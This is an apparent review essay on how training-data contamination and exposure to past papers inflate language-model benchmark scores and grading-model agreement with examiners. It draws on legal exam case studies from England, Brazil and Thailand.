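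Reddy M and Karmakar argue that scores in law and ethics fell furthest because models had been exposed to those questions most often. Their own web search gives little support for this. It flagged 18.1% of science and mathematics questions as available online, 12.7% of questions in professional subjects such as law, and 10.3% in the humanities, where they place ethics. If their explanation were right, mathematics scores should have fallen further than ethics scores, but they fell by only 5.1 points.

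The researchers also hid a word or a wrong option in each question and asked the models to restore it. This test put the share of memorised questions at 72.5%. That figure is probably too high, because language models are good at filling gaps in sentences they have never seen. It also doesn't measure how many marks the models gained from memorisation.

The altered coding tasks in *Benchleaking* raise the same doubt, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 13.3 points on them, nearly as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

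### Comparing questions found online with the rest

Researchers can avoid rewriting questions by sorting existing ones by whether they appear online. *BenchMarker* searched online for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared the average accuracy of ten models on the questions it found and those it didn't. The table shows the five benchmarks where it found more than a tenth of the questions.

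| Benchmark | Found online | Accuracy on those found | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47% | 76% | 78% |
| MMLU | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| ARC (school science) | 39% | 90% | 87% |
| SAT (school mathematics) | 24% | 74% | 79% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 17% | 74% | 76% |

With all 12 benchmarks pooled, accuracy was 81% on questions found online and 76% on the rest. Part of this gap comes from differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. MMLU and ARC supply many of the online questions, and models do well on both. Hard benchmarks such as SuperGPQA, where accuracy is below 50%, supply few.

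Giving each benchmark equal weight reduces the gap to 2 points. The remaining gap depends on HellaSwag and Social IQa, where the search found fewer than one in 200 questions online. Without those two benchmarks, models did very slightly worse on the questions found online.

The 10-point gap on MMLU is larger, but it may also reflect difficulty. Students copy standard questions into flashcards and study sites, and those questions may cover the topics that models know best. Age could matter too, because an old question has had longer to spread. A new law question may test a recent legal change that the model has never read about, so old questions could look easier even without contamination. Age doesn't fully explain the audit's results, though, because almost none of HellaSwag turned up online even though it is older than TruthfulQA.

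Errors in the search could hide a real effect. Human annotators confirmed 86% of the matches in a validation sample, but the search missed many questions that the annotators found online. The group labelled as not online therefore contains some questions that models may have read, which narrows the gap in scores between the two groups.

Removing the online questions did not change the ranking of the ten models. GPT-5's average fell from 87.8% to 87.0%, and removing the same number of questions at random lowered it to 87.1%. These results don't rule out inflated scores, because all ten models may have trained on the same pages and gained by similar amounts.

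### When published solutions seem not to help

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what one would expect from contamination. The study tested 17 models on 150 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from computer-security contests. A typical challenge supplies the code of a flawed encryption scheme and its output, and the solver must exploit the flaw to recover a hidden message. Each model could write and run programs, and had three attempts of up to 100 actions each.

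Official solutions were online for 85 of the challenges but not for the other 65. Across all the models, the success rate was 27% on challenges with a published solution and 42% on those without. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the first group and 68% of the second. Every model did worse on the challenges with published solutions, if the published counts are right. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper gives the same percentage for both groups, but the counts it reports are 9 of 85 and 9 of 65, which would be 10.6% and 13.8%.

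Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination did not meaningfully inflate the results, but the comparison can't establish that. Reading a solution is unlikely to make a model worse at a challenge, so the challenges with solutions must differ from those without in some other way, most likely in difficulty. A 10-point gain in success from reading the solutions would be consistent with the same result if the challenges with solutions were 25 points harder.

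Harder challenges may well attract more official write-ups, since organisers have more reason to explain a puzzle that few teams solved, and the most demanding contests may also be the ones that routinely publish solutions. The mix of topics could also matter, because the models did much better on problems involving well-known flaws in RSA encryption than on those that needed advanced mathematics.

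Human results could help to show whether the challenges with official solutions are harder. Wang and colleagues collected the top ten competitors' success rates on 100 of the challenges, which averaged 81.2%, but did not report them separately for challenges with and without official solutions. If people also scored 15 points lower on challenges with solutions, difficulty would be enough to explain the models' lower scores.

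The challenges without official solutions may also be contaminated, because competitors often post their own. And 102 of the challenges date from 2024 or 2025, so some official solutions may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data. Both problems would make exposure look less useful than it is. Even so, the best models failed more than half of the 85 challenges that had official solutions, so a public solution doesn't guarantee success.

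*AICrypto* also shows that models can score well without having seen the exact questions. Its experts rewrote 135 multiple-choice questions from university exams and practice sites, and OpenAI's o3 answered 97.8% correctly. On 30 proof problems that had never been online, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 85.4% of the marks, compared with 94.0% for the best students. Neither result measures how much exposure raises scores, because nobody tested the models on the original wording or on comparable published proofs.

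### Why there is no standard correction

Measured gains range from nothing to nearly 100 points. MATH scores rose from almost zero to near the maximum, OLMo-7B gained 17 points but then lost most of that gain, and Qwen gained 11 points on average but none on AMC 2023. Developers' own estimates also differ. In reports cited by Bordt and colleagues, Meta estimated that Llama 3 gained up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another, while OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall on GPT-4.

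A simple formula explains much of this range. Exposure raises a model's score by the share of questions it has seen, multiplied by the resulting increase in its accuracy on them. Suppose a model has seen 20% of a test's questions. Exposure can add at most 1 point to its total score if it would have answered 95% of those questions correctly anyway, but up to 14 points if it would have answered only 30% correctly.

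Accuracy without exposure is the hardest part to measure, because the effect of exposure can't be removed from a finished model. *Benchleaking* in effect sets it to zero when recomputing scores, so the reductions of 1.3 to 16.6 points are the most that the detected leaks could have added. Reddy M and Karmakar instead multiply a model's accuracy by the share of questions found online and by 0.4, which gives an inflation of about 4 points for MMLU. This fixed rule would take points from a model that could have answered every question without exposure, but almost none from one that had only memorised a few answers.

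## Statutes, textbooks and past papers as sources of expected reasoning

Reading the statutes, cases and textbooks behind a law exam is ordinary study, not contamination. Past papers and their marking schemes cover the same law, but they also show how examiners turn it into questions and which points earn marks. A model can learn these patterns without seeing any of the test items. Whether this makes its score misleading depends on what people want to conclude from it.

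### Three claims about a law exam score

*Construct validity* is the usual term for this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the ability of interest. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, which they write as M(F) ∧ A → I. A measurement M of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, such as that the test data are independent of the models. The same score can therefore support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

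A high score on a law exam may show that the model knows the law, which can be true even if it memorised the official answer. A stronger claim is that the model can apply the law to new facts. Having read the law in training doesn't undermine this claim, but having read a solved question on the same point does. The model may also have learned to reproduce the solution that the examiner usually expects. Few people would make that claim about a model, but a high score on familiar types of question may show little more.

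Some developers already train knowledge and application separately. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of Chinese legal models, has one training task for memorising statutes and another for matching facts to legal rules. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models can know statutes without being able to apply them well. The study used Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governs many disputes about earlier events. Each model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the provisions that applied and the version of each. Its score was the number of correct choices divided by the number of provisions selected by the model, the court or both.

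At their main reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most of their errors came from citing the new code in old-law cases. Yet the same models correctly identified whether a provision came from the code or an older statute 88% to 100% of the time, and they correctly answered over 80% of questions about which version applies when. The first quiz had only two options and the second only 16 questions, so neither result proves deep knowledge. But a short hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's old-law score from 0.196 to 0.472 at medium effort, which suggests that without the hint it failed to use some of what it had learned. LegalOne-8B, despite its special training, scored 0.093 without a hint.

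An exam with only new-law cases would have hidden the problem, because a model that always cited the current code would seem to choose the right law each time.

Researchers can also test how well models apply law by inventing a statute. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote a law on certifying spacecraft, with exceptions to its exceptions, and gave the models its full text. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly and got the other seven wrong in all ten repeat attempts. By April, the model under the same name got only one case wrong (1.5%). Simpson and colleagues are developing a rule engine that competes with such models, so they have an interest in finding failures. But their design rules out help from textbooks and past papers, at least until the published test cases enter training data.

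### One exception in four kinds of material

Under section 2(1) of the Theft Act 1968, which applies in England and Wales, taking property is not dishonest if the taker believes that he has a legal right to it, that the owner would consent, or that nobody could find the owner by taking reasonable steps. The last belief doesn't count if the taker received the property as a trustee or as a personal representative, such as an executor.

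Teaching materials explain the exception and add examples. Answers to textbook questions from Oxford University Press restate it as an honest belief that the owner could not be found. Educate Change's revision page *Theft As Defined In S1 Theft Act 1968* gives the case of R v Small (1987), in which the court quashed the conviction of a defendant who took an abandoned car, believing that the owner could not be found.

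Past papers can also come with official answers. CILEX, a professional body for lawyers in England and Wales, published *Chief Examiner Comments with Suggested Points for Responses* (2021) for a criminal law exam with a three-mark question on the three beliefs. The official answer lists them almost as the statute does. The chief examiner adds that many candidates wrongly said the taker must actually take reasonable steps, when the law requires only a belief.

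In an invented question, Priya buys a wardrobe from a house-clearance shop and finds £900 taped inside. Assuming that the shop keeps no records, she asks nobody and keeps the money. One phone call would have identified the owner. If Priya truly believed that reasonable steps would not find the owner, the exception protects her, even though she took no steps and was wrong.

| What the model has read | What a correct answer about Priya shows |
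|---|---|
| The statute | It can apply the rule to facts without a worked example |
| The statute and R v Small | It can apply the rule, perhaps by comparing the wardrobe with the car |
| The statute and the 2021 official answer with comments | It can recognise where the rule applies, after a warning about the usual mistake |
| The question about Priya with its answer | It may only remember the answer |

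The source hardly matters for the three-mark question, because a model that has memorised the official answer can state the three beliefs, and the question requires nothing more. The source matters more in Priya's case. Comparing her with the driver in R v Small is ordinary legal reasoning, which most examiners would welcome. The examiner's comment helps a model more, because it identifies the mistake that candidates are likely to make on the new question. A model trained on the same story about a desk and £600 has almost no reasoning left to do.

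Changing one fact makes the test more revealing. Suppose Priya is an executor and keeps a legacy because she believes that nobody can find the heir. The third exception no longer covers her because it excludes trustees and personal representatives, but the official 2021 answer omits that exclusion. A model that repeats the official answer would clear her, while one that works from the statute would go on to the general test of dishonesty.

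Even a newly written question may follow a familiar legal pattern. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) accept that such doctrinal contamination is plausible for their new Thai bar questions.

### Searching training data for disguised test questions

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. Soft contamination is training on such duplicates.

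Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training text. The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software turned each passage and test item into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the passages closest to each item. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether these passages were duplicates of the item, and a stronger model checked the ones it marked as duplicates.

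The search found at least one duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. Standard filters would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and under 1% of those for MBPP.

The MBPP figure depends on the second check, because the first judge wrongly accepted about 5% of unrelated pairs when tested against human labels. With 100 candidates per task, that error rate alone could give almost every task a false match. The figure is still believable because the tasks are so ordinary. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a C function that contains the usual formula but gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. A line like that is closer to textbook knowledge than to a leaked exam question.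 Among the confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63% shared an algorithm but had different problem statements.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on half of each of three benchmarks and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, two-suspect murder mysteries from MuSR, and logic-grid puzzles from ZebraLogic. They trained one version of the model on exact copies and others on semantic duplicates, made by using language models and scripts to rewrite stories, clues or programs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions. They trained further versions on passages from Olmo 3's own data that were close in meaning to the test items but were not duplicates.

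The table gives accuracy in percent on the half used for training, then on the held-out half. For semantic duplicates, it shows the type that scored highest on the training half.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
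| Similar items, not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the held-out half improved as much as the training half, even after training on exact copies, so memory of particular stories can't explain the held-out gain. The mysteries all come from the same kind of logic tree, with clues about means, motive and opportunity, and the model had probably learned how to work through it. Semantic duplicates barely improved accuracy on ZebraLogic, and one heavily altered set lowered it by almost nine points. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of held-out items, because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained about half of its puzzles. The MBPP gain of seven points on held-out tasks is uncertain, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

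Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it reaches unseen items from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. After training on MuSR duplicates, accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed between 28% and 30%. But the model had scored 28% before this training, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. Scores on the comparison test for ZebraLogic also stayed flat, but that test consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

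MBPP gave the opposite result. Semantic duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This gain was larger than the one on MBPP itself, which suggests that the model became better at writing short programs. The evidence for missing transfer therefore comes mainly from MuSR, where the comparison test was weak.

The researchers also tried to use a realistic amount of duplication. They estimated that 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates of a given MBPP task, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then trained three base models on 10,000 examples, replacing 500 of these with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 stories was as follows.

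| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points for all three models. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment also used a generous number of duplicates. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, and the duplication rate came from everyday programming tasks, even though the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. A real training set might contain that much practice for a popular exam, but probably not for an obscure one.

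### What the similar items suggest about legal doctrine

Training on similar items that weren't duplicates barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that shared subject matter doesn't explain the gains. If the same holds for law, training on a wide range of texts about theft would barely inflate an exam score, while training on rewritten past questions could inflate it a good deal.

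The control is too weak to establish that. For MuSR, the closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 is identical, and the researchers found nothing like a MuSR puzzle among them. Most of the similar ZebraLogic items were far easier puzzles. On MBPP's held-out half, similar items and exact copies of the other half both produced a score of 48.8%. The quality of the solutions may also have mattered. The study describes Claude writing them for the duplicates but doesn't describe that step for the similar items. When a weaker model wrote the MuSR solutions, the gain from duplicates was about four points smaller.

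Background reading also matters more for law questions than for murder mysteries. A mystery contains all the facts needed to solve it, but a law question usually leaves out the rule, which the candidate has to supply. The study's judges could count a training item as a duplicate if it supplied the insight needed for the test problem. A textbook paragraph explaining that belief is enough under section 2(1) does that for Priya's question, yet examiners would want candidates to have read it. The study's distinction between duplicates and similar items therefore doesn't separate leaked answers from legitimate preparation.

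Long essays are harder still to classify, because examiners award marks point by point. CILEX's 2021 paper has a ten-mark question on whether Alex, who took a neighbour's lawnmower while drunk, can rely on intoxication. The official answer has ten points, and about six of them would be the same for any drunk defendant accused of theft. A model could learn those six from a textbook, and could also learn from a past paper which points to include and how much to write on each. If every point carries one mark, the model could earn more than half the marks while using few of the facts about Alex.

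An essay question may also combine issues from several past papers without duplicating any one of them. The gain from past papers could then be larger than in the study, because much of the answer is reusable, or smaller, because the model has to select and connect the parts. The study's results on murder mysteries and short programs are not enough to determine which.

### Coaching and disclosed tests among human candidates

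Educational researchers have long asked whether preparing people for a test improves their ability or only their scores. In *Meta-Analysis*, Briggs defines coaching as systematic preparation that combines content review, practice on test items and test-taking strategy. Content review can improve the ability itself, while a trick for eliminating wrong options raises only the score. The total score gain doesn't show how much of it reflects improved ability.

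Messick and Jungeblut (1980), in *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, reviewed studies of coaching for the American college admissions test. The studies had many flaws, but longer courses tended to produce larger gains, with rank correlations above 0.7 between teaching time and improvement. Longer courses may well have taught more of the subject, so these gains could reflect real learning.

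Experiments with disclosed tests are a closer parallel to past papers. *Student Characteristics and the Use of the SAT Test Disclosure Materials* (1982) describes a New York law that let SAT candidates request their questions and answer sheets. In *Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, Stricker (1982) sent this material to two random groups of students who had taken the test in May 1981, and nothing to a third. When the students took a different version in October, the three groups had similar scores.

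*Effects of Item Disclosure on TOEFL Performance* (Angelis, Hale and Thibodeau, 1980) found that disclosure did raise scores on every type of question in TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Students who received six old tests gained more than those who received twelve, although both groups seem to have studied for about the same time. This is probably because the gains were measured on questions from the disclosed tests, and students with fewer tests could study each question more closely.

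These results fit the view that people benefit mainly when exams reuse the same questions, but they are a poor guide to how models benefit. A student may glance at an old paper once, whereas the models in the MuSR experiment trained on each duplicate ten times. The SAT students had also just sat the exam, so they already knew its format and had less to learn from an old version.

*Effects of Disclosing Essay Topics for a New GRE Writing Test* provides the nearest human parallel to legal essays, using an admissions test for graduate schools. About 300 prospective students each wrote one essay on an unseen topic and one on a topic released about two weeks earlier. They did slightly better on the released topics, but the difference was not statistically significant, and scores on both kinds of topic related to other measures of writing skill in much the same way. However, the students saw only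 the topics in advance, whereas a model trained on past papers may also have read the marking schemes.

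## How exposure could raise a grading model's agreement with examiners

A grading model reads a script, compares it with a standard and gives a mark. If the prompt includes the marking scheme or gold answer, the model can use that as the standard. Otherwise it has to rely on what it learned in training.

Suppose a student answers the question about Priya, who kept the £900 she found in a wardrobe, by writing that she is guilty of theft because she never looked for the owner. The examiner deducts marks because the exception depends on what she believed, not what she did. A grader with the key in its prompt can check the student's answer against it. Without the key, the grader has to know the rule or remember the answer. Nagl cites research showing that grading models without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. A memorised answer that raises a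 model's score as a candidate should therefore also help it as a grader.

### What a grader can bring from training

A grader that remembers an answer key can know how many points each part of an answer earns, as well as the right conclusion. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) reproduces the official points table for a Brazilian bar question about a convicted man who has died. The first half of the question is worth 0.65 points: 0.20 for the principle that punishment can't pass to another person, 0.35 for saying that death ends criminal liability, and 0.10 for citing a correct legal provision. A grader that knows Brazilian criminal law could work out the legal points but not what each is worth. If it used those values without being given the table, it had probably read this table or others like it before. The second half of the question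 also gives 0.10 for the citation, so a grader that had read past tables would learn to give that amount.

Marked scripts can help a grader in a different way. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested grading models on two public collections. Essay-BR contains 6,577 Brazilian practice essays with their marks, and ASAP, from a 2012 competition, contains English essays with marks from two trained raters. A model trained on either collection might recall the mark for a particular essay, which would raise agreement only on that collection. It might also learn what the raters tend to reward and how harsh they are, which would carry over to new essays marked by the same people. Human trainees learn from sample scripts in much the same way.

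Agreement can also rise when a model has seen no exam material, because models trained on similar text may share an idea of what a good answer looks like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites studies in which grading models favoured longer answers and answers with citations, whatever their substance. Nagl's review cites evidence that human markers also give higher grades to law exam answers that are longer and use more legal jargon. A grading model that rewarded long, technical answers would therefore agree with examiners to some extent even if it ignored the legal argument.

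### The prompt effect and the exposure effect

Let A(*e*,*p*) be the agreement between a grading model and human examiners on a fixed set of scripts, measured, for example, by QWK. Here *e* is 1 if the answer key was in the model's training data and 0 otherwise, and *p* is 1 if the key is in the prompt and 0 otherwise.

- The **prompt effect** is A(*e*,1) − A(*e*,0), the gain from adding the key to the prompt while the model's training stays the same.
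- The **exposure effect** is A(1,*p*) − A(0,*p*), the gain from having trained on the key while the prompt stays the same.

Anyone who can use a model can measure its prompt effect by running it with and without the key. Measuring the exposure effect requires a second version of the model with different training, which outside researchers can't make for either graders or candidates.

A simple model shows how the two effects interact. Suppose that a grader with no access to the key reaches agreement *b*, and that a key in the prompt raises this by *k*. A grader that trained on the key can recover a share *m* of that gain from memory, but memory adds nothing once the key is in the prompt. Then:

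- A(0,0) = *b*
- A(1,0) = *b* + *mk*
- A(0,1) = A(1,1) = *b* + *k*

Without the key in the prompt, the exposure effect is *mk*. The prompt effect is *k* for a grader that never trained on the key, but only (1 − *m*)*k* for one that did, because that grader already gains *mk* from memory.

This makes a small drop hard to interpret. In the invented example below, researchers withhold the key from two graders that both trained on it.

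| | Key adds little | Grader remembers the key |
|---|---|---|
| A(1,1): trained on the key, key in prompt | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A(1,0): trained on the key, key withheld | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A(0,1): not trained on the key, key in prompt | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A(0,0): not trained on the key, key withheld | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Prompt effect in the trained grader | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exposure effect with the key withheld | 0 | 0.25 |

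The researchers see only the top two rows, which are identical for both graders. One grader may know the subject well enough to mark without the key, or the key may be too vague to help anyone. When the other grader marks without the key, about a third of its agreement (0.25 of 0.70) comes from memory. Only A(0,0) distinguishes the two, and measuring it requires a version of the model that was never exposed to the key in training.

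A large drop in agreement when the answer key is withheld doesn't rule out exposure either. If the key would raise an unexposed model's agreement by 0.30, and the grading model has memorized half of what makes the key useful, withholding it still lowers agreement by 0.15.

Memory can also affect agreement when the key is in the prompt. If the training data included marked scripts as well as the key, the grader may have learned how harsh the examiners are, which would raise A(1,1) above A(0,1). Memory could instead lower agreement if the examiners have since changed the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that graders often prefer what they remember to a conflicting reference answer.

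Researchers often don't know whether *e* is 0 or 1. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) could not rule out contamination in a commercial rating model because the model's training data are not public.

### Agreement among models, agreement with examiners and correct marks

A(*e*,*p*) measures agreement with human examiners. Many studies also report how well grading models agree with each other, and that figure can be much higher.

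In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies classified 100 pupil responses from online mathematics tutoring by what had gone wrong. Two researchers classified the same responses and then settled their differences. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of QWK, which suits categories with no order. The models' agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the researchers' final labels. All three models tended to diagnose a conceptual misunderstanding too often.

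The models could hardly have memorised those labels, because the researchers produced them for the study. Models can therefore agree closely with one another without having seen a leaked key. The prompt may have contributed to their agreement, since all three received the same instructions and 17 worked examples. The researchers had reached an agreement of only 0.59 before discussing their differences, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the two researchers had first matched each other.

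Shared errors also make a panel of graders less informative than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten grading models. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), ten such graders are equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of graders with this correlation would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent ones.

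Better models don't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Exposure to the same exam material is only one possible cause of errors that grading models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that chatbots and models built to make decisions agreed with each other more than with human labels. The study lists shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric and reluctance to give top marks as possible reasons, but its data can't separate them.

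Some legal benchmarks report only agreement among models. According to Nagl, researchers have compared the grader for Magis-Bench, which uses Brazilian exams for judges, only with other models. The models' rankings agree almost perfectly, at 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. That could reflect sound marking or a shared mistake. The main figures from the Thai bar study have the same limit. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that withholding the gold answer lowered agreement among three grading models from 0.77 to 0.47, but this drop isn't a change in A(*e*,*p*).

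In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three grading models also agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. The models' agreement was still not very high, with an alpha of 0.41.

Agreement with human markers doesn't guarantee correct marks either. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human mark but failed on the mark from Amazon's Nova Lite. The human marks came from practice websites, so they are an imperfect standard themselves.

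A grading model and an examiner can agree on a mark that is wrong. An examiner who followed the incomplete CILEX answer from 2021 would give full marks to a script that wrongly cleared Priya as an executor. A grading model that had memorised the same answer would also give full marks, so the two would agree perfectly even though both had missed the student's mistake.

### A search for memorised essays

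Sunkavalli also tested whether the graders had memorised the public essays. The study was pre-registered, so the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them were fixed before data collection. The plan was to take 50 essays from each collection, give every model the first 150 words of each essay and ask it to continue at temperature 0. Sunkavalli excluded essays under 220 words because they left too little text to compare.

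Sunkavalli based the overlap measure on the longest sequence that appeared in the same order in the continuation and the real essay, with gaps allowed. Essays on the same topic share some phrases anyway, so Sunkavalli also ran the test on synthetic essays generated after the models' training had ended. A model would count as contaminated on a collection if its overlap with the real essays was more than three standard deviations above the level for the synthetic ones.

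None of the 22 pairs of model and collection, which covered 11 models, crossed that threshold. The provider had cut off access to the twelfth model, Claude Sonnet 4, before the test, so nobody checked whether memory had affected its marks on the Brazilian essays.

Sunkavalli warns that such probes are weak detectors and concludes only that they found no word-for-word memorisation. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found no detection method that works reliably across types of contamination.

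The test could also miss memorisation that helps with grading, because a model could have memorised an essay's mark or the marking guide without being able to continue the essay. The sample was small. If a model had memorised 2% of a collection, a random sample of 50 essays would contain no memorised essays more than a third of the time. Because a model wrote the synthetic essays, they may also have been easier for other models to continue than students' writing, which would raise the threshold and hide some memorisation.

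The models' marks are some evidence against direct recall. On the ASAP essays, all 11 models marked lower than the trained raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the available range. A model that remembered the published marks should have come much closer. It could still have vaguely remembered which essays scored well, which would improve its ranking of the essays without correcting its harshness.

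On one of the four ASAP essay sets, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with one human rater's scores, while the two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.62. The model's higher agreement could come from memorisation, but it could also come from marking more consistently than the second rater. Choosing the best of 11 models also makes a high correlation more likely.

### OAB-Bench and the handwritten scripts

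Pires and colleagues instead looked for scripts that their grader was unlikely to have read. Their benchmark, OAB-Bench, contains 105 questions from the written stage of the Brazilian bar exam. The grader, OpenAI's o1, receives the official commented answer and points table with every question, so *p* is always 1.

Few marked scripts from real candidates are public. Pires and colleagues found three on the website of a preparatory course, where successful candidates had posted photographs of their handwritten answers. The researchers typed out the scripts and had o1 mark them. They argue that o1 probably hadn't learned from the photographed handwriting, and that recognising a script would at most have led it to give a higher mark.

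| Exam | Examiners' mark out of 10 | o1's mark | Average gap per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 0.04 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 0.28 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 0.24 |

The labour law totals match, but o1 gave 0.40 points more than the examiners for the legal document that candidates had to draft and 0.60 less for the last question. Pires and colleagues describe the overall correlation as strong, but a grader guessing at random would put three scripts in the right order one time in six. All three candidates had passed, so the comparison can't show whether o1 would fail a bad script. It gave the civil law script, which barely passed, 1.4 points more than the examiners did.

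Using photographs protects the scripts from contamination, but not their answer keys. The scripts came from older exams, and the official answers and points tables may well have been in o1's training data. If so, the comparison measures only A(1,1) and can't show the effect of the prompt or of exposure. This is a small problem for the claim that o1 can apply a points table, and a larger one for the claim that it can judge legal writing in general.

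A grader that was biased towards scripts it recognised would often agree more closely with the examiners, because candidates tend to post scripts that earned good marks. The criminal law script had a perfect score, so marking it more generously could only have improved agreement.

The 105 benchmark questions come from exams held in 2024, after the known training cutoffs of the models that Pires and colleagues tested, but newer models may have been trained on them. The project has also published four models' answers to those questions, with the marks o1 gave them, so a future grader might be trained on these 420 marked scripts too. It could then learn to agree with o1 without agreeing any more closely with the examiners.

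## Grading Thai bar essays without the regulation or the gold answer

Unlike OAB-Bench, the mock Thai bar exam run by Akarajaradwong and colleagues used unpublished questions. They then withheld either the grading regulation or the gold answer from some of the grading models.

Three examiners with Thai Bar Council training wrote three 10-point essay questions on partnership and company law, with a gold answer to each. Neither the questions nor the answers were online when the models were tested in early 2026. The Civil and Commercial Code, which the questions test, was public, and so was the 2014 regulation that Thai bar examiners use to grade essays. The models' training data may include both, along with older questions on the same sections of the Code. Two of the new questions are set in 2012 and 2014, so the examiners may have adapted older material, although the date of an invented contract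 is weak evidence of that.

### Eight models among fifty candidates

The candidates were 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the bar, and eight language models. The people wrote by hand for up to three hours without aids. Each model answered each question once, without search, and was told to write like a student in an exam. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets and shuffled them, and the examiners did not know that any candidate was a model. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question.

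| Average mark | Partnership debts | Directors' authority | Shareholders' resolutions | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The models' totals ranged from 8 to 20, and the best human candidate scored 21. Three models reached the usual pass mark of 15, as did 15 of the 42 people. (The paper's text gives two models, but its table shows Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 16.)

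Most models did badly on the partnership question, in which one partner in a grilled-chicken business buys chicken although the other two object. The objection matters between the partners, but all three still owe the seller the price. Three models scored 0 or 1, so they had probably not memorised a solution.

### The eight-tier regulation

The other two examiners also marked the three answers from each of five candidates, 15 in all, without seeing the earlier marks. One of the five candidates, Claude 4.6 Opus, was later one of the grading models and graded its own three answers.

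A panel of 26 models graded the same 15 answers. Each model received the question, the regulation, the gold answer and the candidate's answer, as the examiners did. It returned a tier, a mark and a short explanation.

Under the regulation, a grader first decides whether the candidate's conclusion matches the gold answer and then judges the reasoning. The two judgments together determine the range of marks.

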